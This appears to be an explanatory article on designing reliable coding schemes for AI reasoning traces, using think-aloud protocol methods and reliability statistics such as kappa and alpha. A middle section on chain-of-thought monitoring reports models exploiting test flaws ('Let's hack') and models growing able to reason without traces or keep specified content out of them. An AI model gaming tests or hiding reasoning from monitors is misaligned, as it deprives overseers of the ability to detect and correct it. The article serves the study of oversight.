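# Designing reliable coding schemes for the steps in AI reasoning traces

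## Coding schemes, reasoning traces and measures of agreement

A coding scheme is a set of categories with rules for assigning pieces of a transcript to them. Psychologists have used coding schemes for more than fifty years to study people who talk while they solve a problem. AI researchers now apply them to the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. The researchers sort this text into kinds of step, such as planning, checking or backtracking (dropping one approach and going back to try another). They do this partly to learn how the models solve problems and partly to catch a model that is about to do harm.

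A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. The human counterpart is the think-aloud protocol, a transcript of a person saying what they are thinking while doing a task. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1998) give an example from someone multiplying 24 by 36 mentally, with fragments that include "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four" and "seven twenty." Anyone who knows long multiplication can fill in the missing steps. First, 6 × 4 = 24, so the 2 is carried. Then 6 × 2 = 12, and adding the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144. Finally, 30 × 24 = 720, and 144 + 720 = 864.

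The speaker explains none of this because Ericsson and Simon tell participants to keep their attention on the task and simply voice their thoughts. They avoid asking participants to describe or explain their thoughts because doing so can change the thinking under study, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Even a good protocol is a fairly incomplete record of the knowledge and processes behind the performance.

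Model traces tend to read more like ordinary prose. The invented trace below, for the same multiplication, is divided into segments, which are the pieces of text that each receive a code. Here, each segment is a sentence.

| Segment | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need 24 times 36. | restate |
| 2 | I'll split 36 into 30 and 6. | plan |
| 3 | 24 times 30 is 720, and 24 times 6 is 124. | compute |
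| 4 | So the total is 844. | compute |
| 5 | Wait, let me check that. | plan |
| 6 | 24 times 6 is 144, not 124. | verify |
| 7 | 720 plus 144 is 864. | compute |
| 8 | Double-checking: 864, yes, that's right. | conclude |

The codes come from a codebook, a document that defines each category, gives examples and settles borderline cases. In the codebook for this table, the entry for "verify" might cover segments that recompute or test an earlier result. It might also specify that segments that only announce a check get "plan", and that segments that repeat an answer and state that it is correct get "conclude". The person or model that assigns the codes is the coder. Researchers can test a model coder against a gold set, a sample that people have coded.

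Even eight sentences can be coded in more than one way. Segment 3 contains two multiplications, and a scheme that segmented by clause would give it two codes. Segment 6 tests the old product and also gives the new one, so a second coder could reasonably code it as "compute".

Coders also need to know whether they are reading the raw trace or a summarized or filtered version, which a provider may release in its place. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Summarizing can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, so a count of backtracking in summaries would reflect the summarizer as well as the model.

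### Agreement beyond chance

Intercoder reliability is the degree to which coders working independently assign the same codes to the same segments of a transcript. High agreement is some evidence that the codebook defines the categories clearly enough that applying them doesn't depend only on one coder's judgement. There are several ways to measure intercoder reliability.

Take 100 sentences that two coders have each marked as "verify" or "other".

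| | Coder B: verify | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: verify | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: other | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of sentences on which the codes match, here (20 + 60) / 100, or 0.80. Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each coder had marked 30 sentences as "verify" at random, without reading any of them, both would say "verify" on about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the sentences and both would say "other" on about 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. They would therefore agree on about 58% of the sentences.

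Cohen's kappa takes this into account. With po for the observed agreement and pe for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

Chance left 42 points of agreement for the coders to earn, and they earned 22 of them, which is about half.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as alpha = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the coders disagree on 20 of the 100 sentences, so Do is 0.20. Their 200 pooled codes include 60 "verify" and 140 "other". De is the probability that two codes drawn at random from this pool, without replacement, are different, which is 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199), or about 0.422. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.200/0.422 ≈ 0.53.

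The two coefficients are nearly equal here because both coders used "verify" equally often, so they differ only by the small correction for drawing without replacement. They differ more when coders use a category at different rates. Suppose coder A says "verify" 40 times and coder B only 20, with all of B's among A's. Agreement is still 0.80 and the pool still has 60 "verify" codes, so alpha stays at 0.53. Kappa uses each coder's own totals to estimate chance agreement, so pe falls to 0.56 and kappa rises to 0.55. It's odd that kappa rises, since coder A now plainly has a looser idea of what a check is than coder B. It seems wise to look at the coders' totals as well as the coefficient.

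Raters can be biased toward different categories. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analyzes the judgements of two neurologists who sorted the same 149 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. One neurologist put 84 patients in the "certain" class and the other put 44. They agreed on 64 patients, or 43%, and kappa is about 0.21.

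Alpha has wider uses than kappa because it allows any number of coders, missing codes and different kinds of scale. The choice of scale can change the result. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers rate twelve items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the numbers are only names for categories, and 0.85 if they are quantities, so that a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 5. A researcher coding how confident each sentence sounds would have to say whether the codes are categories or quantities.

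Krippendorff defines 1 as perfect reliability and 0 as none, and says that data anyone wants to rely on should ideally reach 1. Many people cite the cut-off of 0.8 from his 1980 textbook, with values between 0.67 and 0.8 tolerable for tentative conclusions. The coding of the 100 sentences fails by that standard, but it gets a fairly encouraging label from Landis and Koch, who call kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

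Both sets of cut-offs are conventions. Landis and Koch call their own divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' data. The statistics notes *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* print the Landis and Koch labels beside a slightly different set and add, more usefully, that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment. Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of segments that belong to a category, so it can be low for a rare category even when the coders hardly ever disagree. A report that gives only "substantial agreement" leaves out most of what a reader needs, and including the table of counts would add only four numbers.

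### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Reliability is consistency, while validity is whether a code measures what it is named for. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) describes validity as "correctness relative to a desired standard" and compares coding to taking a temperature: a mercury thermometer whose repeated readings agree to within 0.1 degrees is more reliable than an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4. A reliable thermometer can still give invalid measurements if it reads three degrees too high every time.

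The same thing can happen with the invented trace. Suppose the codebook had defined "verify" as any sentence containing some form of the word "check". Two coders applying this rule to the eight segments would both mark segments 5 and 8. Kappa and alpha would both equal 1, but the coders would have measured only how often the word appears. Segment 5 is just an announcement of a check, and segment 8 is worded as a check but contains no arithmetic. Segment 6, the only one in which an earlier product is recomputed, would be coded as "other".

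Adding coders would not expose the fault, because every new coder would follow the same rule. Researchers have to compare the codes with what the sentences do. Even a code based on content cannot establish whether the step affected the answer. To test that, researchers need an experiment in which they alter or remove the step.

Model coders can unanimously accept a claim that human review rejects. Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-14B analyze pieces of program code for security flaws, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jurors received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. In one case DeepSeek-14B had claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. All three jurors accepted this. Two human reviews rejected it, because the functions that measure the string and the functions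 that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the allotted memory is large enough.

The jury made this kind of error repeatedly. Across the analyses from DeepSeek-14B and two other models, people judged 34 to be incorrect, and the jury labeled only 4 of those incorrect. On the DeepSeek-14B analyses, two human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.56, while the jury's agreement with either was about 0.15. These are grades for whole analyses rather than codes for single steps, but the same caution applies to coding steps. All three jurors came from one company and may well share blind spots, which would make their unanimity weaker evidence than it appears. The human labels also deserve some suspicion, because a kappa of 0.56 shows that the experts disagreed about parts of the gold set.

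### Describing models and raising alarms

People want coding schemes for traces for two reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions both. One is to gain insight into how AI systems think and what goals they have. The other is to flag a particular interaction as suspicious, so that a developer can block it, replace the action with a safer one or review it more closely. A monitor is a person or program that reads traces to detect a specified behaviour.

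A coding scheme can be adequate for a paper about average behaviour but far too unreliable for deciding whether to stop a particular agent. In the example of 100 sentences, both coders label 30% as checks because their 20 disagreements cancel out, though both could be wrong about that share. The disagreements do matter for deciding whether a particular sentence is a check, since coder B rejects 10 of the 30 sentences that coder A marks. If the label were "plans to deceive the user" instead of "verify", coder B would not have raised a third of coder A's alarms.

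An alarm does not necessarily need near-perfect accuracy. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false positives may still be useful where the model can easily try again. A monitor's usefulness depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which neither kappa nor alpha includes, since both count a missed warning and a false alarm as one disagreement each. A model, or a person misusing it, may also be trying to evade the monitor, a possibility that someone describing average behaviour on arithmetic problems can mostly ignore.

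Korbak and colleagues base their case for relying on traces on the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. It can return to an earlier layer only through the text, when the model writes a token and that token becomes input for the next round. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the trace at some point, so the trace serves as working memory.

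The argument that models need to write out their reasoning applies only to hard tasks. On easier ones, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and the monitor then depends on the model's tendency to do so. This tendency has been helpful in practice. Models that exploited flaws in their tests or followed malicious instructions often wrote in their traces that they were doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". But Korbak and colleagues cautioned that a trace can omit relevant reasoning, and that the opportunity to monitor traces might be fragile.

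In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

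A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. In tests that explicitly told them to leave specified content out of their traces, recent models also did better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

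So the necessity argument still holds, but for a shrinking set of tasks. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. For anyone designing a scheme, this means that a plan to sabotage a test is a good reason to look closer at a trace, but the absence of one is weaker evidence that the model is not misbehaving than it was a year or two ago.

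### How a model's trace differs from a person's protocol

Much of what psychologists learned about coding applies directly to models, because a vague category is a problem whether a person or a model produced the text. But model transcripts differ from human ones in at least three ways that affect what a code means.

A model uses the earlier part of its trace as input to later steps. In the invented trace, for example, the wrong product in segment 3 leads to the wrong total in segment 4. Ericsson and Simon hold that a properly instructed person goes through the same sequence of thoughts whether speaking or silent, so the words are a by-product of the thinking. Someone working with pencil and paper is closer to the model's situation, because they can use what they have written. A code on a segment of a model's trace can therefore label part of the working as well as a report on it. Researchers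 can't tell from the text alone how much of the working a trace captures. They use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers can also regenerate a trace as often as they like. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so asking the same question a hundred times can yield a hundred different traces, and researchers can count how many contain a check. They can also cut a trace after segment 4 and let the model continue from there repeatedly. They can't do this with a person, who will remember 864 the second time. However, a hundred traces from one model on one problem are more like a hundred traces from one participant than like one trace from each of a hundred participants, and a coding scheme that works on them may fail on the next model.

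Finally, training shapes the trace. People also learn how to talk about their reasoning, and Ericsson and Simon stress that the language of a protocol is the language of the speaker's culture. Model training differs in that it rewards outputs over many thousands of rounds and adjusts the model's weights after each. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this pressure could affect traces. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing keeps the wording readable, and it may drift away from ordinary English. If they reward traces for looking sensible, the traces may stay readable but become less informative about how the model reached its decision. Rewarding final answers for looking good can have a similar effect indirectly, because the same parts of the model help produce both the trace and the answer.

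OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can both increase a model's ability to control what its trace contains. It also reports that as models get better at predicting text in the initial phase of training, they get better at reasoning without a trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

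A codebook's agreement figures therefore apply only to the models whose traces the coders read. "Wait" may mark a real change of approach in one model and be little more than a stylistic habit in the next. Two coders trained to code the word as backtracking would still agree just as often, so researchers have to recheck the category against new traces whenever the model changes.

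## How Newell and Simon took categories from a model of the task

The codes for the invented trace, such as "plan" and "verify", came from a general idea of how people solve problems, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (later Ericsson's co-author) took their codes from the problem itself. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they used protocol analysis in its original, strict form. They first worked out what a person could know at each point in a task and which steps could follow. They then coded each utterance as one of those pieces of knowledge or steps, and compared the coded sequence with the path of a computer program that solved the same problem.

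### States and operators

The Tower of Hanoi is a simple case. Three disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the smallest on top. The solver must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A state is an arrangement of the disks. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and disks on the same peg must be stacked by size, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. An operator is a step that turns one state into another, here a legal move. The states and operators make up the problem space.

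If the pegs are labelled A, B and C, a state can be written as the pegs of the small, medium and large disks, in that order. The shortest solution takes seven moves and passes through the states AAA, CAA, CBA, BBA, BBC, ABC, ACC and CCC. If a solver at AAA says "small one goes on the end", a coder can record the operator that leads to CAA. "Now the big one's free" describes the state BBA. If the solver then moves the small disk back to peg C, the state is CBA again, and the coder can record backtracking even if the solver doesn't say "wait".

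The operators mostly come directly from the instructions. Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994) explain in their practical manual, *The Think Aloud Method*, that this frees the psychologist to study how a person chooses among them.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Newell and Simon also used puzzles in which each letter stands for a different digit:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

The solver learns that D is 5 and has to find the digits for the other letters. A state is now what the solver knows so far, such as that T is 0 or that R is odd, and nobody can see it.

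Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, give a simplified analysis of one participant's session using four operators: work on a column, assign a value to a letter, list the values a letter could have, and test whether a letter can have a particular digit. The opening minutes of the session involve only the first operator.

| The participant's words | Operator | Resulting knowledge |
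|---|---|---|
| "therefore, T is zero" | work on column 1 (5 + 5) | T = 0, carry 1 |
| "2 L's equal an R", "I'm carrying a 1" | work on column 2 (L + L + 1) | R is odd |
| "any two numbers added together has to be an even number" | work on column 2 again | R is odd |

A problem behaviour graph shows this with a box for each state of knowledge and a connecting line for each operator, with time running from left to right. When the participant goes back over something, as with column 2 here, the graph drops down a row and continues from the earlier state. It leaves out, among other things, the digits the participant wrote down and six lines of the transcript spent looking for a letter to work on.

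The computer program consists of rules that each pair a condition with an action. One rule amounts to "if you know a letter's digit, find a column with that letter and work on it". Starting from D = 5, the program uses this rule to find column 1, where it gets T = 0 and a carry. It then applies the same rule to search for another T, which matches the participant's next question, "Now, do I have any other T's?" There are none, so the program uses other rules to choose R, find it in column 2 and conclude that it is odd. After that, the program no longer matches the participant, because this simplified version has no rules for going over column 2 again.

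Researchers write such a program after studying the protocol, so a good match with that protocol proves fairly little. It would be more convincing if the rules also worked for other people. Waterman and Newell report that they needed some version of the rule about using a newly found digit for almost every participant, but had to tailor it to each experiment.

### Multiplying 36 by 24, line by line

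Ericsson (1987), in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement*, prints the whole transcript of someone doing this multiplication mentally. The method taught in school, which is to multiply 36 by 4, then by 20, and add the results, can serve as the task model. Four codes cover most of it. "Retrieve" marks a fact from the multiplication table, "compute" a new number worked out from earlier ones, "hold" a number the person needs to keep, and "carry" a digit that moves to the next column. The words below are from Ericsson's transcript, and the codes and comments are added as an illustration.

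| Line | Words | Code | Role in the task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OK | none | |
| 2 | 36 times 24 | none | the problem |
| 3 | um | none | |
| 4 | 4 times 6 is 24 | retrieve | |
| 5 | 4 | hold | last digit of 24 |
| 6 | carry the 2 | carry | first digit of 24 |
| 7 | 4 times 3 is 12 | retrieve | |
| 8 | 14 | compute | 12 + 2 |
| 9 | 144 | hold | 36 × 4 |
| 10 | 0 | hold | last digit of the second row |
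| 11 | 2 times 6 is 12 | retrieve | |
| 12 | 2 | hold | last digit of 12 |
| 13 | carry the 1 | carry | first digit of 12 |
| 14 | 2 times 3 is 6 | retrieve | |
| 15 | 7 | compute | 6 + 1 |
| 16 | 720 | hold | 36 × 20 |
| 17 | 720 | hold | repeated |
| 18 | 144 plus 72 | unclear | |
| 19 | so it would be 6 | compute | 4 + 2 in the tens column |
| 20 | 6 | hold | repeated |
| 21 | 864 | compute | the answer |

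Seventeen of the 21 lines get a code, and each code comes with a prediction about what follows. After "carry the 2", the person should retrieve 4 × 3 and then add 2, as happens in lines 7 and 8. The predictions also help explain mistakes. The wrong product in the invented trace, 124 for 24 × 6, results from following the same method but forgetting to add the carried 2.

Line 18 is harder to interpret. The sum of 144 and 72 is 216, but the person reaches 864, so they must have added 720. Perhaps they dropped the zero because it adds nothing, or perhaps they began to say "seven twenty" and stopped. We can't tell from the transcript. Some steps are missing. The person never says 4 + 0 or 1 + 7, though the final addition needs both, and never mentions deciding to use the school method.

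That decision matters because people can get the answer in other ways. Someone might multiply 36 by 25 to get 900, then subtract 36. The four codes would still fit some of that person's words, but the predicted sequence would be wrong from the first step. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend a task analysis that sets out all the methods people could use, given what they know.

### Advice on writing and testing the codebook

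The manual by van Someren and colleagues describes how to turn a task model into codes by going through its processes one at a time and writing down what a person would say during each. For a process called "guessing", the codebook might list "Maybe it is X" and "Let's try X", where X is a number. Every code should follow from the model, except for a few that cover things any transcript may contain, such as long silences, complaints and off-topic talk.

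The codes should cover every step in the model that people are likely to voice. They don't have to cover everything in the transcript, because the hypothesis being tested is that the model can account for it. A task-related segment that fits no code is evidence against the model, and a large "other" category can hide that evidence.

One of the manual's main examples is Ronald Hamel's study of architects who thought aloud while designing a play facility for children. Early on, some of their remarks about how the building should look didn't fit anything in his model, which showed him that it had a gap. In the 12 protocols he analyzed, his model allowed 2,818 of the 2,829 transitions from one coded step to the next (99.6%). That figure is impressive only if the model rules out many transitions, because a model that allowed almost any order would do just as well.

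Van Someren and colleagues also want coders to be able to recognize a step without seeing what came before it. Suppose a coder labels "7" as a computation because it follows a carry. The coded transcript then can't be used to show that computations follow carries, since the coder assumed it. Their manual recommends cutting protocols into pieces, shuffling them and giving them to coders who have no stake in the result. This would not work for the multiplication, because a piece containing only "4" could mean almost anything. Van Someren and colleagues accept that coders sometimes need the context, but using it weakens the test of the predicted order.

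The manual recommends reporting intercoder reliability as both percent agreement and kappa, and improving the scheme if kappa is not above 0.70. It advises leaving out irrelevant passages, such as a participant reading the problem aloud, because they are easy to code and inflate the measured agreement.

The manual's own worked example is a good argument for printing the full table of counts. Two coders sort 98 segments into five categories, and the manual reports 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.72, which passes. But the matching codes in its table add up to 78, and the calculation uses 81. With 78, agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.67, which fails. The table also shows that the main problem is category C, which one coder used for 30 segments, with the other agreeing on only 17 of them.

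### Coding by machine

Coding by hand is slow, and Waterman and Newell hoped a program with fixed rules would be faster and more objective. Their program, PAS-I, took a cryptarithmetic transcript already divided into segments and produced a problem behaviour graph. It first searched each segment for key words, turning "Each D is 5" into "D equals 5". It then grouped neighbouring pieces of knowledge with the operators that seemed to connect them.

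PAS-I also filled in steps that the participant had not said aloud. It treated every piece of knowledge as the output of some operator. If a participant said that R was 7, the program searched for steps that could have produced this result, such as trying L = 3 and working out 3 + 3 + 1 in column 2. Finally, it added the steps to the graph, returning to an earlier state whenever a new result contradicted an old one.

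This gap-filling is useful, but it makes the graph poor evidence for the theory behind it. PAS-I added the steps the theory required, so the graph was bound to look more like the theory than the transcript did. Waterman and Newell acknowledge that they had not yet checked whether a different graph would fit the same words. They work through examples and give no rate of agreement with human coders.

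The program could not handle some of the participant's more interesting remarks, such as "I'm only two numbers short, aren't I?" and a comment that the answer had to fit the fact that there were 10 letters for 10 numbers. In both, the participant seems to be thinking about the puzzle as a whole, while the program had been built around letters, digits and columns.

Language models have made automatic coding practical. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In their coding scheme, a state is the set of numbers still available, and an operator is an arithmetic operation or a subgoal, such as trying to make 12. They excluded nearly a fifth of the 6,400 trials because these contained nothing relevant to code. After further exclusions, they used a language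 model to turn the remaining 4,947 transcripts into graphs.

Two of the researchers each took about 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 trials by hand. At that pace, the full set would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded it in under two hours for $74. The researchers compared graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for size. All seven language models they tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, though the gap was modest for the best models.

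They also had a program check every graph against the rules of the game. If a graph used a number that wasn't available or got a sum wrong, the language model had up to five attempts to correct it. This check needs no gold set, so it can run on every trial. It doesn't show whether the player considered the step, since a legal graph may still misrepresent what the player said.

A list of operators also lets researchers count what people fail to try. Players solved 20% of the problems that required division and 59% of the others. Of those who failed a division problem, 47% had never tried dividing. The result on subgoals looks less secure. Players who set one subgoal succeeded more often than those who set none (65% against 53%), but the subgoal patterns were weaker or not significant when Wurgaft and colleagues used graphs from two other language models, which made more errors.

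Some remarks still had no place in the graphs, such as "There has to be some multiplication here", an example from Wurgaft and colleagues. The player has narrowed the search without taking a step, and the scheme has no operator for that. The gap remains even though a modern language model can easily understand the sentence, which PAS-I might not have done.

### Tasks with and without a list of states

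The approach should work well for language model traces on arithmetic and on puzzles with fixed rules. A program can recompute each line and identify backtracking by a return to an earlier state, so the coder doesn't have to decide whether "Wait" signals backtracking. The approach also suits some programming tasks, such as tracing what a short program does with a given input. The states are then the values of the variables, and running the program shows what they should be after each line. The approach is much less suitable for designing a large program from a vague request, because nobody can list the possible designs in advance.

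Even on suitable tasks, a missing step is hard to interpret. Van Someren and colleagues treat it as evidence against the task model unless the person could have taken the step without voicing it. Recent AI models can do a lot of mathematics without written working, so that exception may apply quite often to their traces.

Most of the reasoning that a monitor is meant to catch has no such list of states. A researcher can list the commands an agent can run, but not the considerations that might lead it to deceive a user, or the order in which they would have to come. Hamel's study of architects offers a partial solution. He couldn't list every possible building, so he coded broad phases such as orientation, execution and evaluation, and predicted their order. This keeps some of the predictive value, but a program can't check whether a sentence is an evaluation as it can check 5 + 5, so coders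 have to judge from the wording. Many tasks also have no agreed set of phases to start from, which is partly why the psychologist Michelene Chi looked for categories in the transcripts themselves.

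## How Chi built categories from transcripts

Michelene Chi studied students trying to make sense of science textbooks. Hamel could name the phases an architect goes through, but nobody could list in advance what these students might think. Chi's 1997 guide, *Quantifying Qualitative Analyses of Verbal Data*, describes a method she calls verbal analysis, in which researchers develop many of their categories by reading the transcripts, then apply them to every participant and compare the counts.

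In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) had 14 eighth graders read 101 sentences about the circulatory system, each on its own sheet of paper, and explain what each one meant. A self-explanation is a remark that adds an inference the text doesn't state. The researchers distinguished self-explanations from paraphrases and from monitoring statements, in which students comment on their own understanding. In *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*, VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992) give examples of monitoring from an earlier study of physics students: "Okay, that makes sense" and "Wait. How did they get that?"

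The guide has eight steps, some of them optional. The 1994 study came first, but it fits them fairly well.

| Step | In the study of the circulatory system |
|---|---|
| 1. Reduce or sample the transcripts | Take what students said after each sentence they read |
| 2. Divide them into segments (optional) | Let the coder mark each new idea, without a fixed unit |
| 3. Choose or develop a coding scheme | Self-explanation, paraphrase, monitoring statement |
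| 4. Decide what counts as evidence for each code | Knowledge that goes beyond the text |
| 5. Depict the coded data (optional) | Set out each student's mental model of the circulation |
| 6. Look for patterns | Compare students who explained a lot with those who explained little |
| 7. Interpret the patterns | Ask whether explaining or prior ability accounts for the difference |
| 8. Repeat, perhaps with a different grain (optional) | Code everything again in smaller units |

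### Grain, evidence and ambiguity

The grain is the size of the piece that gets a code. It can be as small as a proposition, a single claim such as "tissues need oxygen", or as large as a whole stretch of argument. Chi advises choosing the grain to fit the research question. A researcher can code whole traces to learn whether a model ever questions its answer, but needs to code individual sentences to learn what it does after finding an error.

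The choice of segment size can change the results a great deal. One sentence in the passage reads "During strenuous exercise, tissues need more oxygen." A student replied that tissues are used more during exercise, so they need more oxygen and nutrients, and that the blood carries these to them. On the first pass, a coder counted one self-explanation, about the purpose of the blood. On the second pass, with segments of about one proposition, the same reply contained three. Neither count is wrong, but readers need to know the segment size to interpret a student's total.

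The finer pass took an extra 200 hours, but it made the coder consider every proposition, including the dull ones. With a coarse grain, coders select whatever catches their attention, and they can disagree about where a self-explanation starts before they try to classify it.

A student's response to two sentences about the septum, the partition inside the heart, illustrates the rule about evidence. According to the text, the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. The student said that the septum was there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up" and was "like a wall". Chi and colleagues counted two self-explanations, because neither the mixing nor the solidity is in the text. The student made the point about mixing twice, but they counted it once. They treated saying "separates" where the text has "divides"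 as a paraphrase. They also treated bridging inferences, which only connect one part of the text to another, as paraphrases, although many people would count these as inferences.

This rule makes "self-explanation" more definite, but a statement can go beyond the text without showing that the student learned something. The student might already have known that the septum is a wall. Coders of model traces can apply the same rule by comparing each segment with the prompt and the earlier part of the trace. The problem is worse for them, because a model may have been trained on many biology textbooks.

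Some remarks were still hard to classify. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a self-explanation was counted when the coder "subjectively felt that new pieces of knowledge had been generated". They also tried to reduce ambiguity during the session. If a student said "Flowing through there", the experimenter could ask "Flowing through what?"

Such questions can also produce new material to code. One student guessed that the point of the hepatic portal circulation, which carries blood from the digestive system to the liver, was to pick up nutrients. When the experimenter asked why, the student repeated the text, then added that people need a balanced diet or their cells won't get the right nutrients. The coder counted two self-explanations, but the student might never have mentioned diet if the experimenter hadn't asked. Researchers can ask a model a similar question, but the answer is new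 text and may not describe what the model was doing when it wrote the original trace.

Coding at two grain sizes tests whether a pattern depends on the size of the unit. If the same students are the high explainers both times, the choice of size matters less. A different member of the project did the finer coding, but this wasn't a reliability check, because the two coders weren't applying the same rules to the same segments.

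The earlier physics study illustrates the steps on patterns and interpretation. Eight college students studied worked examples. The four who later did best on the problems had produced 15.3 self-explanations per example, and the other four 2.8. VanLehn and colleagues report that 85% of the weaker students' monitoring statements were positive, such as "that makes sense", compared with 53% of the stronger students'. A coder who took these positive statements as evidence of understanding would have ranked the weaker group above the stronger one.

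With only four students in each group, the ones who explained more may have been more able. So in 1994, Chi and colleagues prompted students to explain, instead of waiting to see who explained spontaneously, and took their scores on a standard achievement test into account.

### Can a simulation always be made to fit?

Chi contrasts verbal analysis with protocol analysis on five points. She asks people for explanations even though giving them can change what people learn, while Ericsson and Simon avoid asking for them. Newell and Simon studied the process of solving a problem, whereas Chi more often studies what a person knows. Protocol analysts begin with a model of the task, but Chi begins much closer to the transcripts. They test their work by comparing a person's steps with a program's, and she tests hers with counts and statistics. Protocol analysis concludes with a program that can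 do the task the way the person did it, while verbal analysis concludes with a claim about how the knowledge of two groups differs.

Chi objects that researchers can always adjust the simulation to match the participant. If the program's steps differ from the participant's, they can change a rule and run it again. She was well placed to make this objection because she had helped to simulate her own physics students five years earlier.

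The program, called Cascade, learned in two ways. When it lacked a physics rule it needed, it could make one by narrowing a rule that was too general. It also stored how it had derived each line of an example and used this to guide its search in later problems. VanLehn and colleagues simulated a good student by having Cascade rederive each line of the textbook's examples, and a poor student by having it accept the lines without checking them.

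Cascade reproduced the main differences between the two groups of students, including how often they looked back at the examples, when both ways of learning were switched on, but not when only one was. VanLehn and colleagues were surprised that the stored derivations were necessary, and that the "good" version later learned more rules while solving problems even though both versions solved them in the same way.

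Patching the program after every mismatch could not easily have produced these results, because the same program had to simulate both kinds of student with only one difference in how it studied. But VanLehn and colleagues designed Cascade after reanalyzing the protocols it was meant to explain. They also concede that the group differences aren't enough to determine how the students learned, so another program might reproduce those differences equally well.

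Jones and VanLehn (1992), in *A Fine-Grained Model of Skill Acquisition*, set a harder test by matching Cascade to the protocols of individual students. They judged it a good model of the students' goals and inferences, but it didn't cover everything the students did, which shows that matching is harder in practice than in principle.

Chi's objection holds when a researcher can add as many rules as they like, but it is weaker against a program with few rules that has to fit many people. It also applies to her own method, because someone who builds categories from transcripts can keep adjusting the definitions until the coders agree, or change the grain size of the coding until two groups differ. In both cases, the researcher can stop changing the program or codebook and test it on material that wasn't used to develop it.

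### Building categories from model traces

Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, with 1,150 traces from five models that were each given 230 Python programming tasks. Two annotators with more than five years of programming experience read 725 of the traces, covering 145 tasks. They gave short descriptive labels to what the model seemed to be doing in a sentence, a paragraph or a longer section. They then grouped similar labels, went back to the traces and regrouped, and a third person settled disagreements. The final taxonomy has 15 actions.

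| Phase | Actions | Example from a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements gathering | identify the task, understand the context, identify constraints | "I need to generate Python code" (task) |
| Solution planning | recall knowledge, construct the control flow, compare solutions, recognize ambiguity | "That's a bit unclear." (ambiguity) |
| Implementation | write partial code, write complete code | a single line that joins sorted messages (partial code) |
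| Reflection | create unit tests, explore alternatives, identify edge cases, identify flaws, check style, assert that the solution is right | "what if the fixity is empty?" (edge case) |

The annotators then independently coded the other 425 traces. They put any trace they couldn't classify into a "Pending" category, which forced someone to look at it again. Kappa was 0.71. While sorting out the Pending traces, they added one more action, the style check, for remarks such as "I'll make sure the code is properly indented".

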